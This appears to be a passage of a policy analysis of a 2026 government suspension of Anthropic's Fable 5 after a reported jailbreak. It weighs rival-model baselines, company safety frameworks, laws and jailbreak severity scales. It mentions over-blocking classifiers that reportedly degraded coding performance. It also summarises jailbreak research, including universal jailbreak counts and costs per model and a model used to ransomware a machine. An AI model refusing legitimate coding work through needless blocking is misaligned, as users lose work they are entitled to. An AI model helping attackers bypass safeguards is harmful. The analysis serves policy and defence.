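The people who copied GPT-2 disagreed about whether to publish. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who recreated an open version, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. Another person withheld his copy. He explains in *Addendum* that it wrote worse text than even OpenAI's smallest version, but that someone could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model. Some of the five groups OpenAI knew about also chose to release in stages, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter summary of the company's report.

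"Someone else will release it" was a forecast about people who could still choose, and some of them chose to wait. But a single release makes a model available to everyone, so all of them would have had to wait. If five groups each independently have an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 33%.

It is hard to say what the delay achieved. OpenAI's partners used the time to study the model, and found that its text could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect. The report found no malicious use of the versions already published, which could mean that staged release worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release "a useful experiment".

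OpenAI also had a better reason to go slowly than the Commerce Department had in June 2026. OpenAI was publishing weights, which no one can take back, and people who had never had the full model lost nothing they relied on. Fable 5's weights were not being published, and people already relied on the model.

### Restrict every comparable model, or none?

If Anthropic's comparison is right, suspending only Fable 5 is inconsistent. Either the ability that Amazon's researchers found is tolerable in every model that has it, or all of those models need restricting.

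When Anthropic warns that the government's standard would halt all new releases, it is asking a version of "what if everyone did that?". Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, points out that the answer depends on how we describe the act. Here, a rule against every model that gives the public a new means of attack would stop far fewer releases than a rule against every model with a narrow jailbreak.

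Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, may have taken the second option seriously, since he reportedly told the Treasury Secretary that all the frontier models worried him. If he was right to worry, GPT-5.5's ability to match Fable 5 is a reason to restrict both models rather than to spare Fable 5. However, the account is secondhand, and Amazon benefits from showing that Jassy hadn't singled out a company in which it had invested billions. He may also have wanted something milder than suspensions.

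Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, prefers the first option. He told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine", which means locking up its contents as an extortionist would. The model eventually identified the program as ransomware. Jenkins concluded that the government should focus on making systems harder to attack rather than policing a model's existence. Someone who shared Jassy's worry could take the same demonstration as proof that weaker models need restricting too.

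The choice between restricting all and restricting none matters because the effect of suspending several equal models isn't simply the sum of the effects of suspending each one alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three equally capable models each have 100 misusers, who do $10,000 of harm apiece, and 100,000 legitimate users. If only one model is suspended, 5 of its misusers give up and the other 95 move to an equal model, while each of its legitimate users loses $1 of value from the trouble of switching. If all three are suspended, 15 misusers give up and the other 285 have to use the next best tool. If that tool is weak, each remaining misuser does $3,000 of harm with it and each legitimate user loses $5. If it is a good open-weight model, each remaining misuser does $9,000 of harm and each legitimate user loses $3.

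| Models withdrawn | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | $50,000 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
| Two of three | $100,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 |
| All three, weak tool left | $2,145,000 | $1,500,000 | +$645,000 |
| All three, good open-weight model left | $435,000 | $900,000 | −$465,000 |

Withdrawing the first two models prevents almost no harm. Withdrawing the third, if that leaves only a weak tool, prevents about twenty times as much harm as the first two withdrawals together. A regulator who judged each suspension separately would stop after the first and never get to the third. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes the general pattern, in which the result is bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet no individual's choice seems to affect it.

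A first suspension can still make sense as the start of a joint one. With these numbers, and a weak tool left over, it is worth the loss if it has more than about a 7% chance of leading promptly to the other two suspensions. But in June the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, so the order against Fable 5 is hard to defend on that ground.

The last row shows that open-weight models weaken the case for joint action. In this example, suspending all three models does more than nine times as much net damage as suspending one, because every legitimate user loses something and most misusers carry on. Officials who restrict every comparable model therefore need to know how capable the best open-weight one is. A joint restriction would have been pointless for the easy work in Amazon's report, which open-weight models could already do, but it might have been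 worthwhile for long attacks, where those models were still months behind.

### What a delay is worth

Bruce Schneier, writing a week after the order, thought the government's action wouldn't help. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, on his site Schneier on Security, he advises readers to assume that rival frontier models are at most a few months behind and open models less than a year behind. If so, a ban on one model can only postpone the problem briefly.

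Schneier doesn't think the models are interchangeable, though. He says experienced developers had been getting similar results from other models since the previous year using sophisticated harnesses, but that Fable 5 requires much less expertise and prompting. If so, suspending it would have delayed unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

He also accepts that a delay could be useful if people spent it working out what to do, but he saw no organisation able to coordinate that. Defenders could also use the time to repair flaws. If they repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 73% are still open after three months and 53% after six. If they repair only 1% a month, 97% and 94% are still open over the same periods, and the delay achieves very little. The June suspension reduced even this benefit by cutting off Mythos 5 as well.

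### Ways out of the dilemma

A regulator could stop the baseline from shifting by choosing a fixed date, such as January 2026, and measuring every later model against the tools available then. In the example with 3% steps, it would see the full 34% rise. But a fixed baseline becomes unrealistic as time passes. If open-weight models are three releases behind the leader, they have already added 23% to the original harm (1.03⁷ ≈ 1.23), and no regulator can reverse that increase. Withdrawing every stronger model would undo only 11 of the 34 percentage points.

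A regulator therefore needs both comparisons. Comparing the model with a fixed baseline shows whether the total risk has become intolerable, and comparing it with the models now available shows how much of that risk a restriction could still remove. That amount shrinks as open-weight models catch up, so the longer a regulator waits for certainty, the less a restriction can achieve. A regulator that cares about the total risk should set its limit before models reach it.

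Joint restrictions deal more directly with the problem that other developers can supply the same capability. Parfit suggests that trustworthy people can escape this kind of trap by each promising to hold back if the others promise too. He also doubts that arms races are always true traps, since countries can see which weapons their rivals deploy and respond. Developers can watch each other in the same way, because a public release is hard to hide and only a few companies are at the frontier. Training a model is easier to hide, as weapons research was. A government can also order the companies under its control to hold back instead of relying on promises, but it would need China's cooperation to cover the rest.

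A restriction could also expire once rivals catch up. This would end a suspension when it no longer does any good, so a cautious company wouldn't keep losing customers for nothing. But the least careful developer would then decide when everyone else's restrictions end. The baseline would rise automatically each time a rival caught up, much as it does when companies' own policies let them relax safeguards that rivals don't match. The restricted company would also have an incentive to claim that its rivals had already caught up.

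An expiry rule would work better if only models beyond the regulator's reach could end a restriction. If a model within its reach matched the restricted one, the regulator would have to decide by a fixed date whether to restrict both or neither. Under that rule, Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 wouldn't have ended the restriction on Fable 5 in June, but officials would have had to say publicly what they planned to do about GPT-5.5. The match with Kimi K2.7 would have counted in Anthropic's favour immediately, though only for tasks as easy as those in Amazon's report.

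## How do company policies and laws count what other models can do?

Rules differ on whether a developer can defend a model under suspicion by citing what rival models can do. Under a scale that Anthropic drafted after the June order, a jailbreak gets the lowest rating if it gives attackers nothing beyond what other models offer. California's AI safety law does not take rival models into account. In the European Union, developers have extra duties if their model matches the best rival models. Most of these rules cover releasing a model, and few cover suspending one.

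### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

On 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic complained that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for when to act. A few days later it published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic asks assessors to score each jailbreak on four axes:

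- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth: how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
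- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), the example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and the example of CJS-0 is a harmless database attack of the sort found in common tutorials.

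Capability gain takes priority over the other axes. If it is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is public, easy to use and works on everything. By Anthropic's account, every model tested produced the same exploit demonstration, so Amazon's finding would be rated CJS-0.

That result is less certain than it looks, because Anthropic did not publish false-report rates with its comparison. Anthropic lowers the score for capability gain when a technique produces many wrong answers, since the attacker then needs an expert to pick out the right ones. The same reasoning should apply to the tools Fable 5 is compared with. If Haiku 4.5 reported many false flaws along with the real ones and Fable 5 did not, an attacker gained something from Fable 5, and the assessor would have to go on to the other three axes.

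An assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it. A single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, may be alarming enough on its own, even if the technique is narrow. The jailbreak may exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time, or it may combine with other known weaknesses into something worse.

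Anthropic does not make clear whether these reasons can also raise a zero. It tells assessors to stop if capability gain scores zero, but it also treats every calculated score as a minimum. In June the administration's best argument was that a mild failure can be a sign of weak safeguards around a dangerous model. An assessor has to disregard that possibility if a zero is final. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the level even if other models give the same result.

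The draft's main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging component. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines that someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw that month, and assumes that no other tool could have found it. The jailbreak would have given attackers a way into a large part of the internet, so it rates as serious. Anthropic then imagines someone getting the same answer out of a model today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain over existing tools is zero and the scoring stops.

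A CJS level therefore needs a date. Scanners could detect Log4Shell soon after the flaw became public, so the rating in the example could have fallen sharply within days. Assessors may not use their discretion to lower a level during an assessment, but a new assessment after a rival's release could still produce a lower one. This makes the scale useful for deciding what to fix this week, but a long series of low ratings cannot show whether the total danger is growing. This is the usual objection to a moving baseline.

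The baseline is also vague about how many other models must have the same ability. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help with flaws that "many widely available models" can find, but it does not say whether Fable 5 should help when only one or two rivals can find them. One rival would presumably be enough for a developer with a commercial interest in permitting the request, but not for a worried official.

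Anthropic also does not tie any severity level to suspension. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A government could agree with Anthropic that a jailbreak is CJS-3 and still have no guidance on whether to take the model offline.

### The industry's version and its critics

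Anthropic worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and in late November 2026 it still labelled the scale an early draft. By then the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, had released a second proposal, version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the framework's aim as a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. The two proposals are very similar, but nobody has confirmed that Anthropic helped write the Forum's.

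The Forum also scores four components, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. As in Anthropic's draft, capability gain limits everything else. A jailbreak that gets a model to run a denial-of-service attack provides capability gain only if the attack is better than those criminals can already buy from a booter. The Forum's baseline thus includes the black market as well as other AI models.

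A capability gain of 3 means that the jailbroken model attacks about as well as it would with no safeguards. The Forum's scale therefore runs from what outsiders can already do to what this particular model could do unrestrained. The gap between those points may be large for a model like Mythos 5, but a weak model may have no gap. Even a complete jailbreak would then give attackers nothing new, and would presumably score 0 rather than 3.

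The Forum adds that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary measures should deal with it, such as a platform's usage policies and the existing ratings for software flaws. This is a more careful use of equivalence than Anthropic's "informational" label. The Forum has advised against relying on version 1.0 while it takes comments until 21 December, so neither scale was ready to be used to settle a dispute between a company and a government in 2026.

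The fullest outside criticism comes from Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, which calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but warns, based on twenty years of rating software flaws, that a severity score for jailbreaks could leave out important context. The federal government used to set repair deadlines for software flaws by severity score, but its current system also considers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed. Context matters for jailbreaks too, because a technique that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in a model that controls a company's servers.

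This objection is stronger against a company that uses the score to set its own priorities than against a regulator deciding whether to suspend a model everywhere, since the regulator has to consider every place people use it. But the point about exploitation applies to both. None of the four axes measures whether anyone is misusing the jailbreak, even though Anthropic's example of the worst case is an attack in progress.

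Resilient Cyber also doubts that companies can credibly grade their own models, and would prefer grading by a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's competing scoring project and acknowledges the bias. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* raises a similar concern about who writes the rules, but agrees with Anthropic that the June jailbreak was minor at most. The concern is strongest for capability gain, because the developer usually has the best access to the jailbreak and the strongest reason to find that rivals can match it.

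Setting a threshold is hard even for people with no stake in the answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), written four months before the June order, warns that abilities considered advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

### What developers allow themselves when rivals are less careful

The leading developers check a model against their own safety policies before releasing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, mostly in versions from 2025. Companies revise these policies often, so a clause from 2025 may no longer be in force in late 2026.

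In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI compares its models with existing tools in two ways. First, it tracks a danger only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker or for the same cost, using existing tools. Second, for biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, even if a rival's 2026 chatbot gives the same help. For hacking, OpenAI mostly describes what the model itself can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

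If a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's policy allows it to reduce the safeguards it requires of its own models. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival did. It must also judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

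The condition about overall risk is stricter than it may seem, because attackers can try both models. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 80%. OpenAI could drop to 81% and still be more protective than the rival. But if an attacker tries each request on both models, and the safeguards fail independently, the attacker's success rate rises from 21% to 35%. The drop would do no harm only if the rival's model already let through every dangerous request that OpenAI's model stopped blocking.

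There is some evidence that different models' safeguards have different weaknesses. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI says that weaknesses differ by system, so an attacker refused by one model can take the request to another.

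Those results would also help a company that wanted to invoke OpenAI's clause, since they suggest that some rivals are much less protected. But finding no jailbreak with known techniques does not prove that a model has none. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a more recent jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Before Anthropic changed its clause on rivals in 2026, it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. This was under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own share, and to press the US government to regulate. Unlike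 OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the rival.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, gives much more weight to what competitors do. It separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Version 2.2 already let Anthropic relax its safeguards because a rival was careless, and version 3.0 seems to also let it continue development because a careful rival is close behind.

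Google DeepMind goes furthest in making its conduct depend on what other developers do. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, describes some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. It sets itself no condition comparable to OpenAI's, which requires a public admission before OpenAI relaxes its safeguards.

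In its Frontier AI Framework of 2025, Meta undertook to stop developing any model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, if it could not reduce the risk. Read literally, this exempts a developer whose rival has already released an equally dangerous model, because its own model is no longer unique. Parfit's gunmen could use the same defence. Meta narrowed this loophole with a lower threshold, under which it would not release a model that gave significant uplift towards such a scenario. The loophole remains if Meta counts rival models among the existing tools when it measures that uplift.

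None of these clauses would have protected Fable 5 in June, because they let a company relax promises it made to itself and do not bind governments.

Developers also use their own earlier models as a baseline. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reassures readers that the new model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already released. This comparison is reasonable if the assessment of Fable 5 was sound and the safeguards are equally strong, but an error in that assessment would carry over to Opus 5.

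In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI complains that developers usually describe their safeguards by comparing a model with its predecessor, which leaves outsiders unable to compare companies. Under its proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a model fails if attackers can break it with publicly documented techniques that other frontier developers already defend against. This gives developers a reason to match more careful rivals, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can treat a rival's carelessness as a reason to do less.

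### What the law counts

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It excludes risk from information that is already public in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model such as GPT-5.5 or Fable 5, so the exclusion can apply to information found in a textbook or on a website, but not if the only other public source is a rival's model.

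Some of the flaws in Amazon's test material, for example, were in a public catalogue, so California's exclusion would cover a model's description of them, whatever GPT-5.5 could do. Others were new flaws that the researchers had planted. The exclusion would not cover a description of those if the only other way to find them was to ask another AI model.

Amazon's finding falls far below the law's threshold. For cyberattacks, the definition covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, whereas Amazon's researchers guided Fable 5 through several manual steps. The law also gives California no power to suspend a model. The law's definition of risk is still a useful precedent, because it prevents developers from jointly raising the baseline by releasing similar models one after another. But if someone posts a rival model's answer on a website, the website is arguably a source other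 than a foundation model, so the answer would become part of the baseline.

The European Union's AI Act places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer that proves its model equal to the leading rival therefore also proves that these duties apply. Like Anthropic's scale, the definition changes as the most advanced models improve, but equivalence has the opposite effect under the Act, adding obligations rather than reducing them.

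The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties, lets a developer do less if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model" on the risk in question. For example, the developer can skip an independent outside evaluation. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or have gone through the code's full risk assessment with acceptable results. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks of dangerous ability, and must not differ from it in any way that would foreseeably add risk.

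Anthropic could hardly have used GPT-5.5 as the reference for Fable 5. It does not know enough about a competitor's closed model, and it had announced that the model underneath Fable 5 was better at hacking than any other. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 5 fits the code much better. The EU thus accepts equivalence with a model that someone has examined and found safe, but being on sale is not enough to make a model a valid reference.

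The US government has long had a doctrine for the argument that Anthropic made in June. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an item has "foreign availability" if four things are true:

- It comes from a source outside the United States.
- The destination country can actually obtain it.
- It is comparable in quality to the American item.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

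If the Commerce Department finds that all four hold, it is supposed to lift the control or grant the licence. The President can keep the control in place on national security grounds, but the government must then try to persuade the other country to restrict its supply. It has six months, which the President can extend by a year. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress also recognised more generally that controls by one country are less effective when an item is widely available abroad. The doctrine resembles an expiry rule that counts only models beyond the regulator's reach.

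Most of the models in Anthropic's comparison fail the first test because GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and all five Claude models are American. Kimi K2.7 is Chinese, so China could obtain it, and its open weights can be copied freely, so there would be enough supply. The dispute would be about quality. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report, but that does not make it comparable to Fable 5 overall, let alone to Mythos 5 without cybersecurity safeguards. The regulations tell officials to compare function and performance, along with anything else relevant to the purpose of the control. Kimi K2.7 therefore made the order useless if its purpose was to keep Amazon's exploit out of foreign hands, but was irrelevant if the purpose was to keep foreigners from gaining Mythos-level hacking capabilities.

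The government issued the order without an interagency review and has not published an assessment of foreign availability for either model. The procedure for such assessments was written for national-security controls on listed items, and officials could argue that it did not apply to a letter citing a rule on military-intelligence uses. But even if the law did not require an assessment, conducting one would have forced the department to say which ability it was trying to control, and the two sides were arguing about different abilities.

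The administration has since discussed a framework for evaluating the cyber risks of frontier models with OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor's *View* reports that the administration does not intend to publish the details and that developers are to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software. A cheap model that can write the same exploit as an expensive one would then escape review. That would fit officials' position in June, when they treated a model's overall strength as the danger. Without published details, outsiders cannot check how the government weighs what rival models can do, and a developer cannot predict whether it will help to show that other models have the same capability.

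### Should releases and suspensions use the same baseline?

Anthropic's scale applies to models already in use, and the doctrine of foreign availability can end a control already in force. The companies' own policies, SB 53 and the EU code mostly apply before or at release. A rival model may therefore affect one decision about a model but not the next.

There is a good case for measuring attackers' alternatives the same way when deciding whether to allow a model and when deciding whether to suspend it. An attacker who wants the exploit from Amazon's report can get it from the same other models whether a government refuses to allow Fable 5 or suspends it three days later. A company could also exploit different measures, winning approval by arguing that its model adds nothing to what rivals offer and then resisting a suspension by arguing that its customers cannot find anything as good.

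Suspending a model can cost more than delaying its release, because people build their work around a model once they have it. Suppose a new model gives its users $500,000 more value a month than its rivals would. Delaying its release by a month costs $500,000. Suspending it for a month after companies have built it into their products costs the same $500,000 plus, say, $2 million in disruption. To be worthwhile, the suspension has to prevent $2.5 million of harm, five times as much as the delay would have to prevent.

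Customers' reliance on Fable 5 was a weak reason to keep it available in June, because it had been public for only three days and few companies can have rebuilt their work around it by then. Reliance would count for much more after a year. A regulator should be careful about giving weight to reliance, though, because this rewards a developer for signing up customers faster than anyone can test the model. One remedy is to give full weight to the disruption when choosing how to act, with notice periods or exemptions for critical users, but not to treat it as evidence that the model is safe.

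Open weights reverse the problem, because a developer can't suspend a model that people have downloaded. Take the same model, and suppose its developer is 90% confident that it gives attackers nothing beyond what rivals offer. If the developer is wrong, the model does $10 million of extra harm a month until rivals catch up after six months. The mistake comes to light after one month, and the developer then withdraws the model if it can. Counting only those six months:

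| | Access through the developer | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected extra harm | $1 million | $6 million |
| Expected benefit | $2.75 million | $3 million |
| Expected disruption from a withdrawal | $0.2 million | $0 |
| Net effect | +$1.55 million | −$3 million |

Both columns assume the same 90% chance that rival models are equivalent. That is enough to justify a release when the developer can correct a mistake, but not a release of open weights, where the developer would have to be 95% confident just to break even with these numbers. Meta's test of unique capability and OpenAI's "net new" criterion are therefore too weak if a company applies them in the same way to both kinds of release.

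A suspension can also undermine the baseline used to assess other models. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, and a developer using the EU code may use its own earlier model as a safe reference. If officials later find that the earlier model's safeguards are broadly weak, every release that relied on the comparison needs to be reassessed. Amazon's finding was too narrow to require that, but officials who believed it revealed a wider weakness should have expected it to affect more than one product.

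Decisions about release and suspension can therefore use the same measure of what attackers could do without the model. When to act also depends on how much people rely on the model and whether anyone can undo a mistake. A limit on the total danger, measured from a fixed date as OpenAI does for biology, works best before release, when withholding the model disrupts nobody and the developer still controls the weights. The rules compare as follows.

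| Rule | Baseline | Decision it governs | What follows if others have the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft severity scale | Tools and models available on the day of assessment | Response to a jailbreak of a released model | The jailbreak gets the lowest rating |
| Frontier Model Forum's draft rating | The same, including the black market | Response to a jailbreak of a released model | Capability gain is zero, and ordinary measures apply |
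| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Existing tools, fixed at 2021 for biology and chemistry | Release | OpenAI may reduce safeguards if a rival lacks them, on strict conditions |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Rivals without equivalent safeguards | Development and release | Anthropic might lower safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and seek regulation |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Anthropic's lead over competitors | Development | No pledge to pause without a significant lead |
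| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Safeguards that other developers adopt | Development and release | Google DeepMind may not adopt safeguards that others omit |
| Meta (2025) | Existing tools | Development and release | The model may no longer "uniquely" enable the threat |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Attacks that other developers already stop | None; it is a voluntary test of safeguards | Rivals' abilities do not count, but their defences raise the standard |
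| California's SB 53 | Public sources other than AI models | Safety frameworks and disclosure | Nothing; rival models do not count |
| EU AI Act | The most advanced models | Duties on the developer | The model takes on extra duties |
| EU code of practice | A reference model already judged safe | Depth of the risk assessment | Lighter assessment, if the developer knows the reference model well enough |
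| US foreign availability | Comparable items from abroad | Keeping or lifting an export control | The control should end, unless the President keeps it for a limited time |

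## What can be done short of withdrawal, and who should decide?

Anthropic's draft scale measures how serious a jailbreak is but doesn't specify what a government should do about it. The responses officials are known to have considered in June were a fix, a voluntary withdrawal and a compulsory order. The table lists a wider range, from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Finding that would warrant it | Cost if other models can do the same |
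|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | A technique gets routine help, and nobody seems to be using it for attacks | Staff time and some privacy; misusers may move to a model nobody watches |
| Targeted classifier | A repeatable technique gets output that the developer means to block | False alarms for honest users, while misusers get the output elsewhere |
| Routing risky requests to a weaker model | The technique works on a whole class of requests, and the stronger model's answers are clearly more dangerous | Worse answers for honest users, and no protection if the weaker model gives the same dangerous answer |
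| Blocking one function | Most of the harm comes through one function that few honest users need | Small for undressing people in photographs, large for repairing code |
| Verified users only | The technique reaches abilities the public can't get elsewhere, and no quick repair exists | Defenders who can't get verified lose the model, while attackers use its equal |
| Time-limited suspension | Credible evidence of a broad and serious failure, which testers can check within days | Everyone loses the model for those days, for little benefit |
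| Full withdrawal | Testers have confirmed a severe danger that nothing milder controls | A lasting loss, which is hard to justify unless the comparable models go too |

If other models can do the same thing, every response in the table prevents less harm but costs honest users about as much, so the most expensive responses stop being worthwhile first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak would lead to $10 million of harm a month, and that the misusers responsible for 90% of it would move to an equal model. No response could prevent more than $1 million of harm a month. A classifier whose false alarms cost users $300,000 a month may still be worthwhile, but a suspension that costs them $5 million a month no longer is.

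### How Anthropic repaired Fable 5

Anthropic combined two of the milder responses, a targeted classifier and a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the few answers that still get past the classifier aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to Amazon's technique, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have even odds of getting through at least once in 69 attempts. But monitoring can detect an account with dozens of blocked requests.

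Sending the request to Opus 4.8 helps only where Fable 5 would give a more dangerous answer, as it might if asked for a full attack on Firefox. Someone who repeats Amazon's requests now reaches a model that, by Anthropic's own tests, can write the same exploit, so they could still get it unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the requests. If the finding was as minor as Anthropic says, blocking those requests on Fable 5 met the government's demand without making anyone much safer.

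A classifier meant to stop malicious coding requests can block far more harmless ones, because honest programmers vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose that 100 out of a million coding requests are malicious, and that the classifier catches 99 of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each malicious one it stops.

Anthropic has not published the rate of false alarms, and the outside evidence is poor. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 when BridgeMind, a group that runs coding benchmarks, retested the model after its return. BridgeMind blamed needless fallbacks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has verified the result. Opus 4.8 is also a strong coding model, so fallbacks alone seem unlikely to explain the drop. The benchmark may have counted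 some fallbacks as failures.

A developer can start with a broad classifier and narrow it later. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote its rules for what to block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. By August, biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. It promised to refine the cybersecurity classifier too. In the invented example, an 85% cut in false alarms would leave about 15 interrupted requests for each malicious one stopped.

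The broad block was easier to justify in biology than in coding. Anthropic believes that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not get elsewhere, but it makes no such claim about the results in Amazon's report. The block on coding therefore provided much less protection relative to the false alarms it caused.

### Restricting functions and users

OpenAI withheld the strongest hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra from the public when it released the model in September. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company said Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of danger in its own framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI plans to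 widen access through its Daybreak programme.

This closely resembles Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so someone could find a way around Astra's restrictions too. If Astra is as far ahead as OpenAI's rating implies, a bypass could matter more than Amazon's finding did, because an attacker would have fewer substitutes. Restricting these functions at release did less harm to the public than a suspension would have, because nobody's work depended on them yet.

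The Commerce Department chose verified access when it let selected organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Anthropic described them, according to Mayer Brown, as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that joint work on the risks had "yielded significant progress". He also noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Some of what Anthropic offered therefore concerned its relations with the government more than the flaw Amazon had found.

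Verification works better when it checks who users are and what they do, rather than their nationality. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that people can hide their location with a virtual private network, and that nothing in the June order stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers abroad. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program instead gives biology professionals access to versions of its models with looser safeguards. But people who maintain free software in their spare time may have no employer to vouch for them, and they need help with security as much as a bank does.

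### The legal basis of the June order

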